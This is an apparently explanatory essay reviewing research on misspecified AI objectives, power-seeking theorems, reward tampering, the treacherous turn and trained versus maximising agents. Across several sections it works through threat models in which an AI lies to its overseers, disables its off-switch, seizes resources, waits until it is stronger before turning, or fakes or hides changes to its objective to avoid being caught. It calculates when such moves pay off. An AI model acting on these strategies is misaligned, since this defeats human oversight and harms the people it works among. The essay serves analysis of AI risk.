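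Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A person's judgement of which of two outcomes is better carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such judgements. That is expensive, but not out of reach for a large company. Marklund and colleagues arrive at an infeasible figure because they suppose that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion therefore depends on good outcomes being almost unimaginably rare.

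The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns people hate a blackout on Monday can't infer that they would hate one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent of each other. Human preferences are far more patterned than that, and a learning system can exploit those patterns. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that nobody can write down a complete objective by listing outcomes, but it doesn't rule out teaching one.

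Their example of a coding agent at an electricity company is more persuasive than the formula. The company scores the agent on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so the code still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid this trick after seeing it, but could not list every such trick in advance.

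Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer provides, some objective with that much information improves on the starting point, as long as something keeps the agent close enough to its default behaviour. The agent's own weakness could do this, for example if it can't get past (5, 5).

### Objectives that are only slightly wrong

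Suppose the designers now include the omitted good, but give it a tenth of its proper weight, so that the agent maximises √x + 0.1√y. The agent then gives y about 1% of the budget, and the true value is 3.46. This is better than the 3.16 reached when y had no weight, but well below the 4.24 that people had before the agent arrived. The share that goes to y is the square of the weight divided by one plus that square, so a small weight gives y a much smaller share. A weight of 0.5 leads to (8, 2), which is exactly as good as the starting point.

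But a weight of 0.9 gives y about 45% of the budget and a true value of 4.466, compared with a best possible value of 4.472. A maximiser with this slightly wrong objective does almost no damage, however hard it maximises.

A different small error is ruinous. Suppose the designers get the weight nearly right but forget about diminishing returns, and tell the agent to maximise x + 0.9y. A unit of x then always adds more to the score than a unit of y, so the agent chooses (10, 0), just as it would if y had no weight.

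*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another case in which a small error does great harm. Here the objective gives a means some value of its own, rather than leaving something out. An agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward M, but the agent must then stay for a very long time in an ordinary state with little reward. If the objective also gives a twentieth of M for each moment at the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there, and never moves on to the goal.

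These cases help with a question that Carlsmith raises in *An even deeper atheism*, an essay on how far to trust minds with different values. Yudkowsky holds that human value is "fragile", so that losing a single component could make the future worthless. In his examples, a civilisation without boredom replays one perfect experience for ever, and one without consciousness flourishes with nobody to feel it. Carlsmith mentions an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that these are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly. Each example removes a component entirely, which is like giving y a weight of 0 instead of 0.9.

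Some people don't think these futures would be bad. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition, or a life of ideal experiences inside a machine. If they are right, people's true values have fewer components than the first premise suggests, and a simple objective would leave out less.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is called "extremal Goodhart". Among ordinary options, a slightly wrong objective and the true one may produce similar rankings. An extreme maximiser searches a far larger space, where the two rankings may no longer correlate. In that case, the option with the highest score is no better by the true standard than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument "airtight", because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. For example, it never breaks down with √x + 0.9√y,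 but it does so completely with x + 0.9y.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument, as usually stated, sets no lower limit on how different the two sets of values have to be, so it should also apply between humans. If classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, came to disagree slightly about the best kind of happiness, each would regard the others' ideal universe as worthless. Someone whose values changed a little after reading a book would become a danger to their former self. Few people would accept these conclusions, and Carlsmith expects that plenty of humans with unlimited power would create a much better universe than one full of paperclips.

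The human case is only partly reassuring, because people with similar values might still do very different things with unlimited power. Classical utilitarians have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it of life. Carlsmith adds that people mostly get along without having to find out what their neighbours would do with such power, because checks and balances stop anyone from having it.

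### When needs are cheap

Sometimes the agent cannot produce the scored good without some of the omitted one. If it needs one unit of y to produce any x, as a factory needs workers who are well enough to work, it stops at (9, 1). People are then a little worse off than at the start, but they avoid the unbounded loss of the logarithmic version. This protection lasts only until the agent finds a way to produce x without y.

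A powerful AI could meet people's needs with a tiny part of what it has, but if its objective leaves those needs out, it will still take that part for itself. Suppose only the first unit of y matters to people. An agent that has ten units to divide and gives no weight to y still takes that unit, because this raises its score from √9 to √10, or from 3 to about 3.16. The gain from taking the last unit shrinks as the budget grows, but it never reaches zero.

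If the agent gives people a weight of 0.1 and has a budget of ten, it provides only about a tenth of the unit they need. With a budget of 101, it provides the whole unit, because another unit of x would add so little to the score that even this small weight on people matters more. A larger budget therefore helps people, but only if the agent gives them some weight, however small.

Even this depends on diminishing returns to x. A strict paperclip maximiser values the billionth clip as much as the first. If it also put a weight of 0.1 on people getting the one unit they need, it would give them a four-hundredth of that unit, even if it owned a galaxy.

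### Modest targets

Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate, so that beyond some point more of a thing adds nothing. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, tests Russell's claim with such a case. An AI that builds widgets can make 15 by working efficiently, 30 by inventing new methods, 10,000 by dominating the industry, or 10<sup>60</sup> by taking over the world. If it wants as many as possible, it takes over the world. If it wants exactly 15, the efficient factory seems to be all it needs, and it has much less reason to disturb anything else.

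But the world is unpredictable, and output will vary. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets it makes. The expected score is then

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

An ordinary factory can make the second term zero by getting the average right. To raise its score further, the AI has to reduce the variance, which it might do by building spare capacity, seizing control of its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. The objective now rewards extreme certainty instead of an extreme number of widgets.

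This shows that a modest target alone doesn't make a maximiser safe, but it does give the AI much less to gain by taking control. If the factory's output normally varies by about 2 widgets either way, the variance is 4, so perfect control of the world would gain the AI only 4 points. A small weight on other people's welfare could easily outweigh that gain, but almost no weight would be large enough to outweigh 10<sup>60</sup> widgets.

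### Would a clever system read its goal so crudely?

All of these arguments assume that a very capable system would pursue a crude objective to the letter. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds this incoherent. The title refers to an imaginary AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this plan, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He agrees with Bill Hibbard, a critic of Yudkowsky, who had earlier objected to an imaginary AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

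Loosemore argues that any intelligent system would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the Nanny that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a mistake in its design. The story works only if the Nanny replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore says such a system would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and predicts that a system built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

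The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from adopting it. If the Nanny were wrong about whether drips produce pleasure, it would have good reason to accept a correction. But the programmers are telling it that they wanted more than pleasure. The Nanny can believe them completely and carry on without contradiction, because its objective scores pleasure and gives no weight to what they intended. In the same way, the headphone agent may know that the shop's owner would like his customers to be happy without adopting that wish.

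Yudkowsky had to make this distinction himself in a May 2024 note on his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He writes that the complexity of human values matters for what designers must get a superintelligence to want, and that he never meant to say it couldn't understand or predict those values. The reply also undermines Loosemore's prediction, because a maximiser would judge any new design by its present objective, so the Nanny would reject a redesign that led to less pleasure.

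Loosemore has a stronger argument about checking. He suggests using separate code to compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. The answer depends on how the check is built into the design. If approval adds to the AI's score, rewiring is a way to get more of it. If the check is a side constraint that forbids every plan the programmers have not freely approved, Loosemore is right that efficiency would not justify breaking it. But an agent with that constraint is no longer a pure maximiser, and its designers still have to define free approval in a way that rules out flattery and misleading summaries as well as rewiring.

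He also says the frightening stories assume a logical machine with an explicit formula for utility. Nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of that type, but about seven billion human minds already worked differently, by balancing very many weak constraints against one another without a single controlling formula. Today's language models are also large networks without an explicit formula for utility, which is a serious reason to doubt that real systems will be maximisers. It is a weaker reason to expect them to be kind, because some people score high on the Mach IV even though they generally understand very well what their victims want.

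## Why such an agent would deceive, use or displace others, and when it would cooperate

Unlike most things an objective can leave out, people react to what the agent does. They can help it, compete with it, withhold what they own, or switch it off. A maximiser that gives their welfare no weight must still plan for these reactions, and sometimes its best plan is to treat people very well. Two of Bostrom's theses are the usual starting point for working out when that is the case.

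### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent can be intelligent in this sense whether or not its goal is sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

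Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build general intelligence, thinks people read too much into the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's later book of that name, Goertzel (2015) points out that thermodynamics also permits a human head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. Engineers will build a mind, teach it and work with it rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and Goertzel expects this history to shape its goals.

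He is right that a possible outcome isn't necessarily a likely one, and the thesis can't support an estimate of risk by itself. But it does mean we can't infer that a system will mean well from the fact that it is very intelligent. People can also choose a goal deliberately but carelessly, as they did with the headphone agent.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines philosophers' arguments that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that its goal was a bad one. Müller and Cannon hold that a machine better than humans at every other kind of reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should be able to recognise that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Railton notes that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits, and takes this as evidence that people learn cognitive and moral sensitivity together. Dung replies, much as others have to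 Loosemore, that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them or to give up its goal.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has put forward a more ambitious argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is to some extent motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link with motivation. But Dung argues that the link only tells us what to count as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a believer in the link will conclude that it wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not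 comforting".

That seems a good answer to Häggström. Railton's argument is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how minds acquire their abilities. Dung points out that engineers can already train systems to excel at almost any reward, even silly ones like the score in a video game, but leaves open whether all of a superintelligence's abilities could come from such varied rewards. If they couldn't, intelligence would restrict which goals an agent could have.

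### Why different goals lead to similar plans

Bostrom argues that parts of an agent's behaviour are predictable even if its goal is hard to guess. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist, keeps the same goal, reasons better, has better technology and controls more resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008 and called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

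An agent's reasons to become more intelligent or preserve itself can also disappear. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself. Software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

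Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It needs technicians to repair its processors, so it has reason to keep them healthy and on good terms with it until robots can do the work more cheaply. If they would leave once they knew its goal, it has reason to lie to them. A hospital that needs the same electricity is a rival, and the machine might outbid it or get its supply cut off, depending on which lets it calculate more digits. Power station owners have resources the machine could use, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings are themselves physical resources. Anyone who can switch the machine off can end the calculation, so it has reason to reassure them, make itself indispensable, or disable the switch.

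Decent people have instrumental reasons of this kind too. A surgeon who loses her job can't treat anyone, and lying about her complication rates might help her keep it. She tells the truth because she cares about her patients and because there are things she won't do. A Machiavellian maximiser has a similar reason to lie, but it has neither of her reasons to be honest.

Goertzel finds the convergence thesis too vague to test. Bostrom claims it holds for "a wide range" of goals, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90%, 1% or 0.01% of them. He suspects humans are projecting their own evolved concerns, much as a dog might predict that all future super-dogs will care about meat and running in fields.

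### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do some of the counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to any given state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

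Suppose a robot is at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can stay forever, either by the desk or by the window. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states (off, desk and window). Being off is the best outcome in two of them, and going right is best in the other four. If the room had nine places to stay, being off would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

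The proof depends on swapping rewards. If being off is best under a reward function, swapping the rewards for "off" and "desk" makes going right best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and when the room has more than one place, some that favour staying on are left unpaired. Turner and colleagues prove this for any case in which the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another. Among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the action with the larger set of outcomes as the one with the smaller. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it a mistake to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

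They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later relative to reward now. E is the average over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A robot by the desk that can stay or move to the window has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

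The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally, see the whole state of its world, and live in a world with finitely many states and the right symmetries. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

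I think the meaning of "most" matters more for answering Goertzel's question. The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose among them at random. They could make "off" the best state once the robot has finished its work, and an optimal robot would then go there. Turner and colleagues reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. So their theorem supports the claim that if designers give no thought to shutdown, the objective they write will probably favour avoiding it.

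The model also contains nobody the agent could harm. In the example, the robot stays switched on by walking into a room, at nobody's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which value the future highly will tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

### Guarding the reward

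A cleaning robot that covers its camera lens to see less dirt does little harm if that is all it does. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a much more capable agent would go further.

They illustrate the argument in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward matches the number on the box, or its reward matches the number the camera sees. A sensible agent will test them if it can do so with little effort. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box, and the reward matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent works to control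 what the camera sees and cares about the state of the world only as a means to that end.

The designers can't prevent this by choosing rewards more carefully. However well they match rewards to good outcomes, the agent can conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward rather than the outcomes, and no observation can refute that. It then acts to keep the camera reading 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference all threaten this, and more energy can always make the camera a little safer. The agent therefore competes with people for all available energy, and wins if it is strong enough. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen derives the catastrophe from six assumptions and puts its probability above 35%.

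The argument assumes that the agent wants whatever best explains its past rewards, but training an agent on a reward does not necessarily make that reward its objective.

Whether the agent goes from guarding the camera to taking all the energy also depends on how risky a fight would be. If the camera is already 99.9% safe, starting a war with a 1% chance of losing makes the agent's position worse. But if people plan to take the camera away and have a 10% chance of success, the same war looks like a good idea. Human efforts to correct such an agent can therefore give it a new reason to fight.

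### A bargain or a seizure

Suppose an agent and the people around it have 100 units of something that both can use. If they cooperate, the agent gets 50. If it tries to seize everything, the fight destroys five units, so the agent gets 95 if it succeeds, with probability p, and nothing if it fails. If each unit is worth the same to the agent, seizure has an expected value of 95p, which is more than 50 when p is above about 0.53.

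If the value of resources to the agent grows as their square root, it compares √50, about 7.07, with p × √95, about 9.75p. Seizure is now the better choice only when p is above 0.73. The agent is less willing to risk its first 50 units because the next 50 would add less value, not because it cares more about others.

People could also offer the agent more than half. The table gives the smallest share for which it would keep the peace.

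| Chance that seizure succeeds | Share needed if every unit has equal value | Share needed if value grows as the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 23.8 |
| 0.7 | 66.5 | 46.6 |
| 0.9 | 85.5 | 77.0 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

As the agent grows stronger, it can leave people worse off without starting a fight. They can keep the peace by giving up more and more, until at p = 1 they have only the five units that a fight would have destroyed. If the concessions make the agent stronger, each one also increases how much people must give up next to keep the peace.

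The agent can improve its position by hiding its intentions. If p is 0.4 this year and will be 0.9 next year, it does best to cooperate now, seize later, and hide its plan while people can still stop it. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule it out, but sees no reason to think it especially likely, and suggests studying when weaker AIs behave this way. As the example shows, such a study should check whether an indifferent agent expects to grow stronger, which gives it reason to wait, and whether people would intervene if they learned its plans, which gives it reason to deceive them.

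### What keeps a bargain in place

Repetition can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the two sides agree to split a new 100 units equally every year, and after each year there is a 90% chance of another. The agent can expect 500 units in total if it always keeps the bargain. If it takes 95 in the first year and people refuse to deal with it afterwards, it gets nothing more. Even if the theft is certain to succeed, the agent gains by cheating only when the chance of another year is below about 47%.

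But this assumes that the people it robs can still refuse to deal with it. If the agent seizes the source of the units, it gets 95 every year. Repetition then multiplies the gains from seizure and from cooperation by the same factor, so the threshold is 0.53 again. Repeated dealings therefore protect people much better against theft of the units than against seizure of their source.

Concern for its reputation with third parties can also deter the agent. If it also earns 30 units from other partners who would abandon it after an attempted seizure, p must exceed 80/95, or about 0.84, for the attempt to be worthwhile. An agent that can produce those 30 units by itself has no such reason to hold back.

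When power is equal, p may be about 0.5. In the linear example, that is just low enough to deter an attack, and only because fighting is wasteful. Allies who would defend the victim lower p further, as do locks, guards and courts.

All of these protections work by changing what the agent can expect to gain or lose, so they weaken as the agent grows stronger. A stronger agent has less to fear from retaliation, needs fewer partners, and is more likely to win a conflict. Bostrom writes that his pi machine's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to compute more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

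Cooperation might last longer among complex agents than between two simple maximisers. Goertzel doubts that advanced AIs will be separate selves fighting over resources, and thinks they may fuse into something like a distributed network of minds. He draws on Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which questions the usual assumption that an agent is clearly separate from its environment. If an AI develops through constant exchange with people, they may be more a part of it than an obstacle to it. Goertzel also argues that AIs that keep a fixed objective would lose out to AIs that are free to build successors unlike themselves.

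If this is right, it weakens the case for self-preservation and fixed goals as universal aims. It gives less reason to doubt that AIs would seize resources, since powerful successors need energy and materials too. A stable peace among AIs might also exclude people. For example, three AIs, none of which could defeat humanity alone, might cooperate perfectly and have a 90% chance of defeating it together.

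### Rewriting an objective to earn trust

The treacherous turn is a problem for the agent as well as for people. If people can see that the agent will have reason to turn on them later, they have reason to switch it off now, even if it would much prefer to get the 50 units. To avoid this, the agent needs a way to commit itself now to not turning on them later.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that has raised itself to roughly human intelligence. Its programmers are alarmed and ask what it can do to reassure them. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its objective to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. This serves its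 old objective, because it will make more paperclips with divided efforts than if it is switched off. Later it realises that everyone else also has reason to fear it, and it gives a third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. It also makes its code easier to read, so that people can check the change.

By the time this AI is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, reputation and the threat of retaliation would no longer restrain it. The new objective still protects people because it changed what the AI values, so the AI no longer wants to do that.

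A maximiser could gain by changing its objective, rather than just pretending to, because others may respond to the objective itself. If a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you unless your values change, pretending won't help. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent should change its objective when it expects that doing so will better serve its present one. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it, and that they can at least partly observe its objective. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would therefore have no such reason to change its objective.

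The agent would do better still by faking the change, if nobody noticed. Suppose an honest rewrite secures 50 of the 100 units for paperclips, while a fake one secures 95 if nobody notices and leads to shutdown if somebody does. These payoffs are the same as those of the bargain and the seizure, so honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection is above about 47%, or about 27% if value grows as the square root of the units secured. Inspectors therefore have to be reasonably good at spotting fakes, though not perfect.

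Miller and colleagues describe a subtler trick, in which the AI really does change its objective but first hides a program that will later change it back. Changing back would work against the new objective, so the AI searches its own code for anything its earlier version may have hidden.

An agent might also rewrite its objective for reasons other than earning trust. If it has to split $100 with someone, it might make itself hate any share below $80 so that the other party settles for $20. If both do this, they get nothing. An agent might also make itself want revenge in order to deter attackers. It might even change its objective more than once. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies by adopting an equal mixture of their two goals. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree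 because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips. An AI's concern for humanity could disappear in the same way if a powerful enough rival demanded it.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as exceptions to a strong version of orthogonality, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. They do not think the exceptions make AI safer overall, and write that nothing in their analysis "weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI". The reassuring case also depends on people being able to inspect the AI's objective. The AI in the story can show its programmers the code that determines its objective. A large neural network has no such code, so it would struggle to prove that its objective had changed, even if it had.

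## Would training produce a maximiser at all?

The paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself to earn trust has an objective that somebody wrote down. A trained neural network has only the dispositions that its training happened to produce, so the arguments about what a maximiser would do apply to it only if training turns it into something like one. People who expect this usually make three claims together:

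- Training selects for high reward, so behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common.
- The trained system wants reward, or some other simple goal.
- It pursues that goal without restraint.

Hardly anyone doubts that reinforcement learning selects for high reward. People disagree about whether this selection gives an AI a goal, whether anything would restrain the AI in pursuing it, and how much of today's AI comes from reinforcement learning.

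### Planning as a source of ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defends all three claims for one kind of AI. He predicts that unless somebody invents techniques that don't exist yet, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) of this kind will lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He says most people who worry about AI catastrophe don't expect this, and he counts himself in a smaller, more pessimistic camp.

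Byrnes argues that an AI that can found a company and run it for years isn't choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks that in practice there are only two possible explanations. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. The other is imitation, where the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

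The AI that worries him most combines reinforcement learning with planning. It learns how the world responds to its actions, predicts the results of different plans, and learns from reward which results to prefer. It then searches for the plan that scores best, even if its designers would hate that plan. If it has learned that a happy human is good, it may find that drugging people is the most reliable way to make them happy. If it is penalised for lying, only the lies that somebody catches bring penalties, so it learns that getting caught is bad.

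Byrnes supports this with the experience of people who built such systems before language models dominated the field. In one of his examples, a student used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs by keeping the high scorers, to produce a player for five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. The resulting program chose moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, so it won by default. This is good evidence that selection finds loopholes, but poor evidence about goals, because the program probably had no representation of winning. The step from loopholes to ruthless goals depends on the AI doing its own searching, as a planner does, whereas here the evolutionary algorithm did the searching.

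Commenters asked how he knew that there were only two explanations. He allowed that ordinary programming can also produce impressive results, but doubted that it could reach superintelligence, and said he would expect to have heard of any other approach. That is a reasonable guess about the state of the field, but it doesn't prove that no other approach exists. The two explanations can also combine in a single system, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when they do.

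### Approval Reward

People seem to be a counterexample. Byrnes thinks the human brain also runs on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not sociopaths. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he explains this by positing a built-in reward that he calls Approval Reward, alongside the brain's rewards for eating when hungry and avoiding pain.

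The reward is strongest when you and another person, say Zoe, are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased, you feel good, and if she seems upset, you feel bad, so you come to want her to like what you do. The reward then generalises to times when Zoe is absent but you imagine what she would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day. The reward also makes people proud of following rules when nobody is watching.

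Ordinary reward does not have this effect, he argues. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules, the robot will learn to want you to notice it following them, rather than to want to follow them. The button responds only to behaviour you can see, whereas Approval Reward responds to thoughts, because the brain's reward system has access to the brain's own plans. A person who is only considering a theft can feel ashamed, even if the theft would certainly go undetected.

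The same mechanism explains how people can want something and wish they didn't. A simple maximiser that values X also values wanting X, because wanting X helps it get X. But people also feel pride or shame at the thought of being someone who wants X, depending on what the people they admire would think. So someone can crave sweets and disapprove of the craving, or be glad that their values have changed since they were twenty.

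Byrnes extends the idea to long-term plans and to institutions. He thinks someone who saves for a car is motivated less by the benefit in three months than by the immediate pride of saving and telling their friends about it. He also estimates that about 99% of people follow and enforce social norms because they take pride in doing so, so police and courts only have to control the remaining 1%. The guards and courts that make seizing resources risky depend on this pride, because most guards would refuse a bribe even if nobody would find out. If no AI had such a motive, every institution run by AIs would have to protect itself from its own staff.

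Approval Reward is a hypothesis. Byrnes locates it in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, but whether those groups exist is also conjecture. His everyday examples fit the theory, but they also fit others. For instance, the person saving for a car may simply care about the car. Approval can also reward bad conduct, as when a gang member is proud of a robbery. One commenter reported starting to feel proud of selfish acts after replacing their imagined audience with a fictional character they had chosen. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the proposed mechanism, in which changing the imagined audience can change what a person is proud of.

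If the hypothesis is right, an AI built on reinforcement learning will lack this restraint unless its programmers put it in, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that. He strongly doubts it would work in a powerful AI.

### What language models get from imitation

Today's language models don't behave like ruthless planners most of the time, and Byrnes attributes this to imitation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, which enables them to produce similar text. Byrnes claims that almost all of their abilities come from this stage. The people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, so the models mostly aren't either. The models also pick up traces of Approval Reward, because people have it and their writing reflects it.

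Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which Byrnes thinks matters much less. One of his reasons, highlighted in a comment on his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), is that imitation teaches something with every token (a word or part of a word), while reinforcement learning needs far more tokens to teach anything new. A model pretrained on a 10,000-token solution to a maths problem gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it writes a solution of that length itself and may get only a single verdict at the end, right or wrong. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly makes the model better at choosing when to use reasoning methods it has already learned from people.

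*RL in Name Only?* makes a related criticism of the theory behind this training. Researchers usually describe the training as a Markov decision process in which each state is the text so far. The paper argues that the usual assumptions make the problem so degenerate that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. This criticism applies to how researchers describe the training and doesn't show how the training affects a model's behaviour.

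Commenters object that developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did at the time of the studies Byrnes relies on, and they cite experiments in which reinforcement learning gave models new abilities. Byrnes replies that the share of computing power is the wrong measure. He argues that a developer could use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining and still get most of the model's abilities from pretraining, because each reward carries so little information. The reply is fair, but his claim remains hard to check because there is no agreed way to divide a model's abilities between the two stages.

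Byrnes is still not optimistic about language models, because he expects one of two outcomes. If they keep getting their abilities from imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence through planning and reward. If someone does get them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialists. He expects the resulting system to be ruthless either way, and he thinks the first outcome is more likely.

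### Millions of models in a sealed box

A commenter pointed out that people invented writing without an example to copy, so a good enough imitator of people should be able to invent things too. In reply, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in that position might develop new sciences and industries, as humanity has since 30,000 BC. He thinks language models as we know them could not, and that any change that enabled them to would also remove their good behaviour.

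He first argues that a language model has to change its own parameters to build on its discoveries, because storing them only in the text it is currently reading would not be enough. He compares this to a long line of clever people trying to invent linear algebra without ever having seen it, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. Linear algebra consists of many connected ideas, and nobody could absorb enough of them in an hour to add anything.

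There must then be some way to choose which new ideas the models learn from. If they keep whatever seems right to them, errors build up until they are learning nonsense. Byrnes concludes that the choice has to depend on the consequences of using an idea, meaning whether it works. As the process continues, the models learn more from this test and less from human writing. If each round of study adds new material equal to a tenth of everything already there, human writing makes up about half of the total after seven rounds and less than 1% after fifty.

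However, a small share of the training material can still have a large influence. A sixty-year-old scientist learned most of what she knows after childhood, but she may still hold the scruples she learned as a child. Similarly, learning to prove theorems doesn't directly conflict with honesty, so fifty rounds of mathematics might not change a model's honesty. Byrnes has a good reply about the scientist, which is that her Approval Reward has kept working all her life. A language model has nothing built in to renew the good character left over from its training.

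Some commenters suggest that developers could do the renewing. In character training, developers write a description of the character they want and train the model on responses that fit it. One commenter thinks there is a more than 50% chance that repeating this during later training would keep models decent while they became as capable as very good scientists or entrepreneurs, and is only somewhat less confident about superintelligence. Another consideration from the same discussion is that people who pursue a goal too single-mindedly often notice that they are neglecting something else they value and correct themselves. A model that began with decent values might do the same.

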